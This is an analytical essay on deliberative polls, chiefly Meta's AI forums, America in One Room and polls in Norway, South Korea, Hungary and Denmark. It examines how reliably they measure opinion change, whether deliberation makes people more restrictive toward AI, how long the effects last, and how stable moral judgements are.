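Social pressure could also change people's rank order. Goyal and colleagues associate conformity with everyone moving toward the average and keeping their rank. That makes sense within a single group, but the 2022 forum had 2,069 small groups. For example, Maria might start at 4 in a group that averages 7 and move up to 6 under social pressure, while Tom starts at 5 in a group that averages 3 and moves down to 4 for the same reason. Maria was below Tom and is now above him, although neither weighed an argument.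 Random assignment limits this effect by keeping most groups' averages fairly close together, but the increase in reordering that needs explaining is also small. Calculating rank correlation separately within each group would help account for this effect.

A third survey some weeks later would be a better test of carelessness. People's third answers should resemble their second if they had settled on new views, but their first if they had filled in the second survey carelessly.

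Researchers can also reduce random error by combining several questions about the same issue. Luskin and colleagues did this in many of their polls. For example, their measure of support for tougher punishment in the 1994 British poll averages the answers to 15 questions, so one careless answer has little effect. Goyal and colleagues instead analyse each question separately.

### Missing answers and missing people

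The Meta surveys let people answer "no opinion", and Goyal and colleagues could include someone's answers to a question only if that person gave a number both times they were asked. In 2022, "no opinion" fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent of deliberators' answers and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent of controls' answers. In 2023, it fell from 9.2 to 5.9 percent among deliberators and hardly changed among controls. Deliberation seems to have helped people form opinions, but the measures exclude those people on the questions where they did. Goyal and colleagues assume the exclusion doesn't bias their results, but acknowledge that it might.

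Including everyone who answered each survey would create a different problem, because the average can change when people who had no opinion form one. Suppose 90 people each answer 5 on both surveys, and another ten have no opinion on the first but answer 9 on the second. The average of all available answers rises from 5 to (90 × 5 + 10 × 9) ÷ 100 = 5.4, although nobody who started with an opinion changed it. Among people who answered both times, the average stays at 5. Averaging all the answers is better for describing what the public thinks after deliberating, while averaging only people who answered twice is better for finding out whether they changed their minds.

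People who drop out between surveys can also distort the results. Nearly all the Dallas deliberators completed the second survey, but NORC lost 257 of its 1,101 controls, or 23 percent. Suppose Democratic controls dropped out at the same rate and those who remained didn't change their views on baby bonds. For Democratic controls as a whole to match the deliberators' fall of 3.31 points, the dropouts would have had to fall by about 14 points (3.31 ÷ 0.23), which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 10.

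Dropout among controls therefore can't explain that result. But it could hide a change of half a point, because the missing people would only need to have moved by about two points. The risk grows with each further survey. NORC's later follow-up reached 463 deliberators and 710 controls, so about a third of the original control group was missing.

### Which questions to count

Researchers often sum up a poll by counting the questions that moved in a particular direction, and the result depends on which questions they include. In Dallas, 73 percent of the 26 extremely polarized proposals showed significant depolarization, compared with 51 percent of all 47. The higher figure is the right one for testing Fishkin and colleagues' theory, but it doesn't describe the whole weekend.

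Choosing proposals on which the parties started far apart could also make later convergence look larger than it was, since random error would have exaggerated some of the starting gaps. This effect was probably tiny in Dallas because each party's average came from more than a hundred people, whose random errors would mostly have cancelled out. The comparison with the controls removes much of what was left.

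The mix of topics matters more. The parties moved significantly closer on all five of the polarized immigration proposals but on only three of the six about the environment. If the organisers had asked more questions about climate and fewer about immigration, the same participants and discussions could have produced a lower total. Questions about the same subject are also not independent tests. Four of the 26 proposals concern the Affordable Care Act, and someone who came to see the law more favourably might well have changed their answers to all four. The Meta forums have the same problem, because in 2022 the same people answered all 71 questions, many of them about related rules for virtual spaces.

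The number of cases counted as "two-sided" depolarization can also depend on how the term is defined. By one of Fishkin and colleagues' definitions, a narrower gap between the parties counts as two-sided even if only one party moved. In discussing their results, they identify two-sided depolarization on three environmental, five economic and three health proposals, but their summary table lists only five two-sided cases among the 26 proposals. One of the economic cases is baby bonds, on which both parties moved in the same direction.

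## Whether deliberation makes people more restrictive

Whether people left a discussion wanting more rules depends on what each proposal would do, so averages, party gaps and rank correlations can't show it. There is some reason to expect that they would want more, especially with a new technology, because a briefing lists dangers that most participants had never considered, and asking for protection is a natural response. But the briefing also lists benefits, and people may worry less about something once they know how it works.

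The polls differ on whether deliberation makes people more restrictive. On AI, they suggest that discussion makes people more accepting of the technology's use but less willing to let companies use it without telling them.

It also matters whom a rule restricts. Requiring a chatbot to ask before it draws on old conversations restricts the company and gives users more say, whereas banning romantic chatbots restricts both the company and its users. Someone could want many rules of the first kind and none of the second.

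### Prisons, reactors and borders

The British participants of 1994 lost some faith in prison, which is one kind of restriction, but stayed tough on crime.

Later polls were similarly mixed. In America in One Room, participants became more favourable to admitting refugees and less favourable to a $15 minimum wage, so they wanted fewer limits on both migrants and employers. The first-time voters of 2024 became more opposed to repealing the Affordable Care Act, which restricts what health insurers may do. Neither a general preference for rules nor a general dislike of them would produce this combination.

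In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Halting was the restrictive choice. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among panel members who chose a side, 57.0 percent wanted to resume construction before they received any information, 59.3 percent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 percent after a three-day deliberative session. The panel recommended resuming construction.

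Opinion therefore moved slightly away from restriction, and nearly all of that movement came before the three-day session. The shares leave out undecided people, so they would not change if the undecided joined the two sides in the same proportions as everyone else. Without a control group, a two-point rise is too small to attribute to the poll. Still, the figures show that several days of attention to a feared technology didn't turn this panel against it.

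### AI in Norwegian public services

Norway held one of the first deliberative polls on AI in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked about the state using AI to decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole.

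The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support among 118 deliberators and 89 controls. The scale runs from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

| Use of AI | Deliberators | Controls | Change beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | +0.88 |
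| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | +0.97 |

Support rose by almost a point on all three, but hardly changed among the controls. Parole, where a mistake could keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous, remained the least popular use, but participants went from leaning against it to leaning slightly in favour. The three shifts were similar in size, which suggests that participants were warming to government AI in general as much as they were weighing each use separately.

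Arnesen and colleagues link the change to knowledge, because participants also reported knowing more about AI and about how the authorities currently make these decisions. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the discussion.

The sample was also unrepresentative. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random and ended up with about 200, of whom 61 percent had higher education, compared with 37 percent of those drawn. Voters were over-represented too, and people over 70 were under-represented. Reweighting the answers by age, gender and county barely changed the results, but it didn't correct for education, which seems more likely to affect what people think of algorithms.

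The questions covered only whether the authorities should open up the use of AI. A participant might have moved from opposition to support while also concluding that a human official must make the final decision, and the answers would show only the first change. Meta's forums included questions about such conditions.

### Consent and secrecy in Meta's 2023 forum

Meta's October 2023 forum was about how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes four separate national deliberations, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a total of 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls. Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

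Chang and colleagues compare how deliberators and controls changed on 36 questions in each country, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. Ten of the 30 are moves toward tighter limits, and six are toward looser ones. In another seven, people became more favourable to a practice on condition that users know about it and, in some cases, can control it. The other seven concern the sources and perspectives a chatbot should draw on, and are hard to classify as more or less restrictive.

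The table shows the change beyond controls for some of the main proposals. A positive number means deliberation raised support, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user is informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90* | 0.00 |
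| Use them if the user is informed and can view and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Be as humanlike as possible even if the user isn't informed | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Keep to friendly companionship, not romance | +0.32 | −0.43* | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | −0.35 | +0.60* | −0.08 | +0.11 |
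| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | +0.24 | −0.42 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

The clearest restrictive shift was against chatbots using past conversations without telling the user. Opposition rose from 43 to 57 percent in Brazil, 49 to 62 percent in Germany, 36 to 47 percent in Spain and 36 to 52 percent in the United States. Participants objected to not being told rather than to chatbots remembering them. When users were notified and could view and delete the history, support for the same practice rose in all four countries, to between 78 and 88 percent.

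Support for limits on emotional uses of chatbots mostly held steady. Before deliberating, at least two thirds of participants in each country wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship, and between 73 and 78 percent wanted this afterwards. A large majority also still wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default.

In Germany, three of the eight significant changes were toward looser limits. German deliberators became more willing to let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots and less supportive of restricting chatbots to friendship. Relative to controls, they also became less opposed to people secretly using AI in their relationships with others. But on all three questions, the deliberators had started out significantly stricter than the controls, and the two groups moved closer together. On romance, for example, the deliberators went from 3.77 to 4.31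 while the controls stayed near 4.8. Regression to the mean could explain some of this, but not Brazil's turn against secret use of past conversations, because the Brazilian deliberators also started out stricter than their controls and then moved further away from them.

On how often a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot, participants in the United States and Spain moved away from both the strictest and the most lenient answers. They could choose at every response, periodically, on registration, or never. The share choosing every response fell from 34 to 19 percent in the United States and from 22 to 6 percent in Spain. The share choosing never fell in every country, most of all in Brazil, from 12 to 4 percent. An average of the American or Spanish answers would show a move toward less disclosure and hide the fall in support for no disclosure.

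Some apparent shifts toward restriction came mainly from people forming an opinion for the first time. The share of Americans who thought that a chatbot with an entertaining personality shouldn't answer questions outside that role rose from 43 to 58 percent. "Don't know" responses fell from 24 to 13 percent, while the share who disagreed fell by only about three points. The American control group's average moved in the same direction by about half as much, and the difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant.

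### Optimism about AI and support for safeguards

People can become more hopeful about a technology and also more demanding of the companies that sell it. Participants in the 2023 forum turned against the secret use of conversations, yet the share who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 78 to 82 percent in Brazil, 56 to 61 percent in Germany, 66 to 75 percent in Spain and 50 to 54 percent in the United States.

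Participants became more concerned about some risks and less concerned about others. In the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 percent, and in Spain from 53 to 64 percent. Concern about privacy increased in all four countries. But fewer people agreed that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically, and in Brazil the share who thought that chatbots spread fake news fell from 41 to 32 percent. Participants seem to have replaced some general fears with more specific ones, although Chang and colleagues report these results without comparing them to the controls.

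Trying a chatbot may explain part of the rise in optimism. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys, so some had evidently tried one in that time. They may have liked it for reasons unrelated to any argument they heard. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban treat the rise in optimism as an established effect of deliberative polls but say it is still unclear how the effect varies between demographic groups.

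Chang and colleagues found that people who had never used chatbots were generally more cautious than those who had, for instance about offensive answers, but that the two groups' views mostly moved in the same direction during deliberation and ended up closer together.

A company could therefore cite the optimism as public approval, and a regulator could cite the answers about secrecy as a demand for rules, without either misquoting the forum.

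### Agents, wearables and high-stakes tasks

Later forums were about AI agents rather than chatbots. The October 2024 forum had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033.

CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises the answers on 19 proposals. Participants wanted to actively choose whether an agent remembers their behaviour, rather than have a default setting or a single request for permission. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions first and to tell users when they are picking up on emotional cues. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users couldn't see what was happening.

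Opinion of AI became more favourable in several of the five countries, as it had in 2023. Agreement that proactive agents are intrusive fell, as did agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI. The latter had risen in the 2023 forum, so discussion doesn't reliably increase it. The summary mostly describes the safeguards people preferred after deliberating, so strong support for a safeguard could mean that the discussion persuaded them or that they already wanted it.

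The industry-wide forum of November 2025 asked Americans and Indians what agents should be allowed to do. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became open to riskier uses if the agent protected privacy or had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms, and Meta adds that they preferred this to having agents infer them from location or language.

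An agent that must stop and ask for approval can't act as fast or as independently. But people attached this requirement to uses they would otherwise have rejected, so their answers let agents do more things, with less freedom in how they do them. The 2023 answers about past conversations followed the same pattern.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that 300 Americans and 250 Indians agreed that users should control when devices such as smart glasses observe their surroundings and record data. They disagreed about who should make the other rules, which is possible even when two publics want a similar amount of restriction. Americans preferred to let individuals decide, even in public places, and to let workplaces and schools set their own policies. Indians slightly preferred that the government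 set the rules for public places, and they saw a significant role for it in workplaces and schools too.

### Formats that ask for rules

A citizens' assembly is more likely than a deliberative poll to end in a list of rules, because its organisers ask it for a list of recommendations. The Snohomish County assembly, for example, produced 35 recommendations on AI. A member who believes that existing law is good enough has little to add to such a list. The number of recommendations also doesn't show whether members wanted more rules at the end than at the start, since an assembly doesn't normally survey them on the same proposals twice.

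An assembly can advise a county to use AI more rather than limit it. But even this advice is likely to come with conditions, because adding one can win over lukewarm members. In a poll, the same members would each record a 5 or a 6 in private.

Surveys can also find strong support for regulation without any discussion. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave respondents arguments for and against requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions. A majority found the argument about government overreach convincing, but 74 percent supported the requirement, up from 72 percent in 2024. Support was 77 percent among Republicans and 76 percent among Democrats. If three quarters of the public already favour a rule, a panel that recommends it may only be reporting what its members thought before they deliberated.

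### What moves a room one way or the other

Transcripts from Shaping Our Future, a 2021 event, offer some evidence on why groups' opinions shift in a particular direction. Students from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political reform in one session and climate and economic reform in another, on the online platform that Meta's forums later used. Goyal and colleagues linked 6,232 statements by 617 participants to changes in their groups' average opinions on eight proposals.

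Goyal and colleagues had an AI model score each statement as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). The model also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the speaker justified the point and how new it was to the discussion. They then compared groups that discussed the same proposal, allowing for the group's starting opinion and the number of statements.

Each additional point of average support in a group's statements was associated with a shift of 1.60 points toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose two groups start with the same opinion of a carbon tax. The statements in the first average out as neutral, and those in the second average 1.5, halfway between neutral and supportive. The second group would be expected to end about 0.8 points more favourable to the tax. If the statements in both groups scored one point higher than usual for justification, the expected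 difference would grow to about 1.0. The novelty of the arguments made no significant difference, which is a little surprising if people change their minds because they hear new arguments.

The link between what people say in a discussion and how the group's opinion changes may not be causal. A participant whom the briefing had already persuaded would both speak in favour and give a higher rating afterwards, even if nobody in the room influenced anyone else. To check this, Goyal and colleagues looked only at people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28 percent of a group. Their opinions also moved in the direction of the discussion, by 1.19 points for each point of support. So the result doesn't come only from speakers' own opinions, but the silent participants had read the same briefing and may have reacted to it in the same way as the speakers.

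The scores are rough. When four graduate students labelled a sample of 40 statements, all four agreed on only 37.5 percent of them, although the AI model usually came at least as close to the consensus as an individual student did. The justification score records whether a speaker gave examples or anecdotes, which is narrower than good reasoning because a vivid anecdote can mislead.

These results give no reason to expect deliberation to favour limits in general, since a group whose members speak against a rule should move against it. A consistent shift towards limits would need another cause, such as arguments for limits being easier to illustrate. A story about a chatbot that harmed a teenager is easier to tell than one about the useful products that a rule prevented. The mock juries' tendency to raise damages may have had a similar cause, but Goyal and colleagues did not test whether one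 side of an argument has this advantage.

Because the analysis compares groups discussing the same proposal, it also explains differences between groups better than it explains a shift shared by every group in a poll. Opinion on a proposal can shift across an entire event because of the reading material, the experts everyone heard, or the organisers' wording of the question, all of which a sponsor could influence.

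### Could the organisers or the sponsor steer the result?

Meta considered this suspicion when it set up its forums. The 2023 forum had the usual safeguards of a deliberative poll, including an advisory committee that vetted the briefing materials. The outside reviewers for the 2025 forum included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics in India. Meta says its process helps guard against bias.

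These precautions make crude manipulation difficult. A digital rights organisation would probably object to a briefing that left out privacy. The online platform also removes the influence of a human moderator, because software manages the queue, limits each turn to 45 seconds, and takes every group through the same arguments. But the 2023 committee also supplied many of the experts, and some of the 2025 reviewers served on the panels. If the reviewers all overlooked an argument, the experts might well have too.

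A control group doesn't solve this problem, because subtracting the controls' change leaves in the briefing's full effect, whether the briefing was fair or not. A direct test would randomly assign participants to one of two briefings, written by teams with different views of AI and both approved as balanced. If both groups ended up with the same views, the choice of writers is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

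The results give some reassurance about corporate sponsorship. Meta's business depends on personalising what its users see, yet the largest restrictive shift in its 2023 forum was against personalising chatbots without users' knowledge. Meta would presumably have avoided that result if it had controlled the outcome. Support for AI also grew in the Norwegian poll, which was about government services and didn't discuss any chatbot company's product, so corporate sponsorship can't be the only reason people become more supportive of AI. However, Fishkin and Siu took part in both projects, and a shared way of preparing materials could have had similar effects in each.

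The wording of the proposals is a more serious problem, and deliberation doesn't fix it. One 2023 proposal would let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". Another would let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. The second permits almost everything the first does and drops a safeguard, so people who care about consent should like it less. After deliberating, participants in all four countries rated it higher on average, with 6.63 against 4.70 in Brazil, 5.36 against 4.31 in Germany, 5.66 against 4.41 in Spain and 5.02 against 4.55 in the United States.

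Mentioning romance seems to have mattered more than removing the safeguard. The difference between the two averages shrank between the surveys in every country, but it also shrank among the controls, so discussion can't explain all of the narrowing. Anyone who had seen only one of these questions would have had a different idea of how much freedom the public wants users to have.

A sponsor can also shape the result by choosing where to poll and what to ask. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. One of its guiding questions in 2024 was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which presupposes that they should. In 2025, the forum asked where users see the most value in agents. Balanced materials can help participants answer such questions well, but are less likely to make them ask whether a company should release the product at all, or whether the government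 should license it.

The way a sponsor reports the answers can also affect how restrictive the public appears. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says that the results "broadly suggest" support for a vision of personalised AI, then mentions personal superintelligence on the horizon. CDDRL's account of the same forum begins with transparency, consent, security and privacy. Meta does mention that people's support depended on transparency and user controls, so its summary isn't false, but a hurried reader would think the public more permissive after reading Meta's page than after reading CDDRL's.

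According to the Living Library, a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr examines who commissioned deliberative projects run by large technology companies, what each project was allowed to consider and what came of it. What a panel is allowed to consider may matter most for whether it looks restrictive. In October 2025, Stanford ran a poll whose agenda came from a law instead of a product. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act, including the legal responsibilities of companies whose algorithms help to make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. Participants could support or reject legal duties for developers, a choice that a question about personalised experiences doesn't offer.

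## Whether deliberated judgements last

A deliberative poll records what people thought at the end of one event, but a law or company policy based on it can stay in force for years. Anyone writing such a rule therefore needs to know whether the participants would still agree with it later. The longest follow-ups suggest that most of the change in policy opinions fades within about a year, while participants' increased interest in politics lasts longer.

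### Four kinds of stability

Suppose the town's deliberative poll on banning cars ends with an average rating of 8 for the ban. That judgement could be stable in four senses. The same people might still give an average of about 8 if researchers ask them again next spring. They might give an equivalent answer to a differently worded question, such as whether drivers should keep their access to the centre. Another random sample of residents might arrive at about 8 after deliberating. Or the participants might still endorse their answer after hearing more evidence and thinking for longer.

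Researchers have mostly tested whether people give the same answer later. Psychologists have tested the effect of wording, but mainly with moral dilemmas and without deliberation. After people deliberated in Meta's 2023 forum, their answers about users' freedom still depended heavily on whether the question mentioned romance.

Few organisers pay for the same poll twice, so the closest substitute for repeating one with a fresh panel is to compare polls that included similar proposals. In the 2023 poll on democratic reform, NORC and its partners found that support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions after their release rose from 50 to 65 percent. Among the first-time voters of 2024, support for a similar proposal rose by a similar amount but ended 15 points higher than in the 2023 poll. The higher level isn't surprising in a panel of teenagers. Stanford's lab helped to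 run both polls, so they were not fully independent tests.

The effect of further reflection on deliberated judgements remains largely untested. Follow-up surveys reach people who have gone back to their ordinary lives, and most of them have presumably stopped studying the issue.

### Ten months after America in One Room

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants and the controls again in July 2020, during a presidential campaign and a pandemic. They gave each person a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) by averaging the person's answers to the 26 extremely polarized proposals, after reversing the scale for proposals that liberals tend to favour. A rating of 8 for admitting fewer refugees therefore counts as 8, but a rating of 8 for a $15 minimum wage counts as 2. Someone who gave only those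 two answers would score 5.

The table shows the participants' average scores. The last column is the distance between the first and third averages as a share of the distance between the first and second.

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later | Share of shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
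| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

On immigration, participants moved 1.17 points in the liberal direction over the weekend, but ten months later they were only 0.33 points from where they had started. On the economy, they moved half a point in the conservative direction, and nearly all of that shift later reversed. These opposite moves partly cancel out in the overall score, so it understates how much opinions changed over the weekend. The shift on health care did not mostly reverse, but it was small to begin with, and the pandemic could have changed anyone's views on that subject.

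Even the remaining third of the overall shift, 0.09 points, probably overstates deliberation's lasting effect. Fishkin and colleagues report that, compared with the controls, the long-term effects "appear to wash out". PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants had "for the most part reverted" in both their policy views and their feelings toward the other party.

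These averages may hide some lasting changes on individual proposals. But the broad pattern is hard to dismiss, because the largest shifts of the weekend, on immigration and foreign policy, had mostly disappeared.

### More engaged voters

In October 2020, a year after the event, 91 percent of the participants intended to vote for one of the two main presidential candidates, compared with about 86 percent of the controls. The two groups differed much more in which candidate they chose. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants and by 4 among the controls.

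Oddly, the weekend affected people's votes after its effect on their policy views had gone. Fishkin and colleagues think deliberation produced a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls did and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. By the following July, they had also become more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they seem to have picked it up on their own.

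The 28-point lead is a poor measure of deliberation's effect, however, because the participants were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the controls from the start. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted the controls' votes from their earlier characteristics, and applied it to the participants. The model worked well for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started slightly left of centre, with policy scores between 3 and 5.

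Fishkin and colleagues also estimated that the weekend's shift in policy views added about 2 percentage points to later support for Biden among all participants, and about 5 among those who had started slightly left of centre. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the shift and the vote. Attention to the campaign had a similarly modest effect on whether people intended to vote, adding about 2.5 points. The results were similar when the researchers used official records of who had voted.

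A year after the 2021 poll on climate and energy, participants still seemed to be using their conclusions. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that participants who considered climate important were much more likely to want Democrats to control Congress than participants who didn't. In the control group, the importance people gave to climate made hardly any difference. The importance they gave to crime, which nobody had discussed at the event, made about the same difference among participants as in the control group.

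This is good evidence that deliberation can change how people vote. It is less useful for learning what the public has concluded about a policy, because people can pay more attention to politics and vote more consistently with their priorities while returning to their old opinion of a carbon tax.

### Other polls, shorter and longer gaps

Opinions lasted better after the 2023 poll on democratic reform, whose participants NORC and its partners surveyed again about three months later. Support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions had risen from 50 to 65 percent and then fell to 58, keeping about half of the gain. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots had risen from 57 to 64 percent and was still at 64. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at polling places had risen from 49 to 72 percent and then fell to 59, but among Republicans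 it had risen from 31 to 63 percent and fell only to 59.

All these changes remained significant compared with the controls. But the organisers' summary includes only policy changes that passed that test, so it can't show what share of opinions lasted. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*, participants also discussed campaign finance and Supreme Court reform, neither of which appears in the summary. These participants were also followed up after three months rather than ten, and those months didn't fall in the last year of a presidential campaign. People may also hear fewer partisan arguments about voting procedures than about immigration.

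The first-time voters who deliberated in 2024 returned home during an election campaign. Siu's conference abstract, *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, mentions "some persistent opinion changes" in surveys before and after the election, but gives no figures.

The most discouraging follow-up comes from Kaposvár, Hungary, where 108 residents discussed unemployment and European integration over a weekend in June 2008. *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event* (Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer, 2015) compares 90 of them, 14 months later, with 96 people who had been interested in the event but hadn't attended. Opinion had shifted on half of the 20 questions by the end of the weekend. The share of participants who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38 to 17 percent, then rose to 43 percent by the follow-up. Support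 for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53 to 80 percent, then fell to 59 percent.

Lengyel and colleagues credit the poll with lasting effects on only two questions. On the first, participants wanted 10 percent of tax revenue to go to the European Union before the event, 23 percent after it and 19 percent a year later, while the controls barely moved from 15 percent. The second was about opening up the market. Participants ended roughly where they had started, but the controls turned against the idea, so the poll may have kept participants from doing the same. With 20 questions and fewer than 100 people in each group, chance could account for one or two such results. Over the whole period, the participants' opinions changed no more than the controls' did.

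Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that in Denmark's 2000 deliberative poll on the euro, support for joining rose from 45 to 56 percent and opposition from 37 to 43 percent, as nearly all the undecided participants chose a side. At least a fifth of participants changed their minds more than once. Three months later, participants still remembered what they had learned, including arguments they disagreed with, but according to Lengyel and colleagues their opinions had moved partway back toward their original positions.

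### Does fading discredit the judgement?

Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberated judgement doesn't have to last to be useful, at least when the purpose is to consult the public. The organisers want to know what people think while the issue is fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards memories fade, people return to their usual friends and news sources, and events give them new and perhaps one-sided reasons to think differently. None of this changes what the panel concluded when it was best informed, so its answer can still serve as a recommendation. Similarly, courts don't reopen a trial because the jurors, a year later, have forgotten half the evidence and returned to their first impressions of the defendant.

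The comparison with a jury works best for a one-time decision, such as whether to finish building a reactor. A standing rule applies for years to people who nearly all never deliberated. If even the participants return to their old views after a few months, the rule may soon rest on a judgement that hardly anyone holds. People may resent the rule, and the next government could win votes by repealing it. People also learn things from ordinary life that they can't learn in a weekend, such as what a policy is like to live under.

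A follow-up survey can show that people have returned to their original views but not why, and the reason affects which answer is better. If they have forgotten the arguments, the answer they gave just after deliberating was better informed. If they have since heard a good objection that the briefing left out, the later answer is better. Social pressure may also explain the reversal, either because friends at home pushed them back or because their discussion group had pushed them to change their answer in the first place.

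The Danish result counts against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation, because people's opinions drifted back while their knowledge lasted. They could still have forgotten why the facts mattered. Organisers could test this by contacting participants a year later and reminding half of them, chosen at random, of the arguments on both sides. If only the reminded group returned to the answers they gave at the end of the event, forgetting would be a good explanation.

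Fishkin and colleagues' defence seems right for a one-off consultation. They accept that fading is a problem for the larger hope of a more deliberative society. It is a problem for standing rules for much the same reason. Consulting a fresh panel every few years would answer part of the objection and show whether the original judgement recurs.

### Asking the same moral question twice

The modest rank correlations that Goyal and colleagues found in Meta's control groups suggest that some of the change between surveys is unrelated to the effects of deliberation wearing off. Moral judgements also vary from one day to the next, though people might expect them to be more stable.

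Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs kept reappearing with the details in a different order. In the larger of two experiments, which analysed responses from 52 people, participants made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three that divided people. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

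If someone usually picks patient A but has a 14 percent chance of choosing differently each time, the chance that two of their answers conflict is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 percent.

Many of the reversals look like close calls, because people were less consistent when the two patients were almost equal by their own priorities. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since on the divisive pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Inconsistency on close calls is a problem for anyone trying to learn a person's values from their choices, because close calls reveal the most about how someone trades one consideration against another.

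In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Some relied increasingly on the factor they cared about most, while others kept changing how they weighted each factor. Keswani and colleagues point out that the people who simplified their approach might have worked out what mattered to them, or might just have been tired. Developers should want an AI system to learn from the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but they can't tell from a list of choices which case it is.

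Other moral questions give similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had people judge the same "sacrificial dilemmas", in which someone can sacrifice some people to save others, three times at intervals of about a week. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8 to 20 percent switched between saying that the person should and should not make the sacrifice. The researchers say in Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) that answers to other moral questionnaires were no more stable, which suggests that people didn't switch just because these dilemmas are unusually hard. Rehren adds in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that reasons couldn't easily explain the changes.

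The way researchers ask a question can also change the answer. In six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues showed in *Moral preference reversals* that which of two acts people judge more moral can depend on how they are asked. In most research on wording, different people see each version, so the number of individuals who are inconsistent is very uncertain. If 60 percent approve of an act under one wording and 50 percent under another, anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of people might answer differently if they saw both. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave both versions to the same people in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

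None of these participants had deliberated, so their reversals don't show that deliberated judgements are equally unsteady. Discussion might give people reasons they can remember and apply again. Researchers could test this by asking deliberators and controls the same questions twice in the weeks after an event and comparing how often people in each group contradict their earlier answers.

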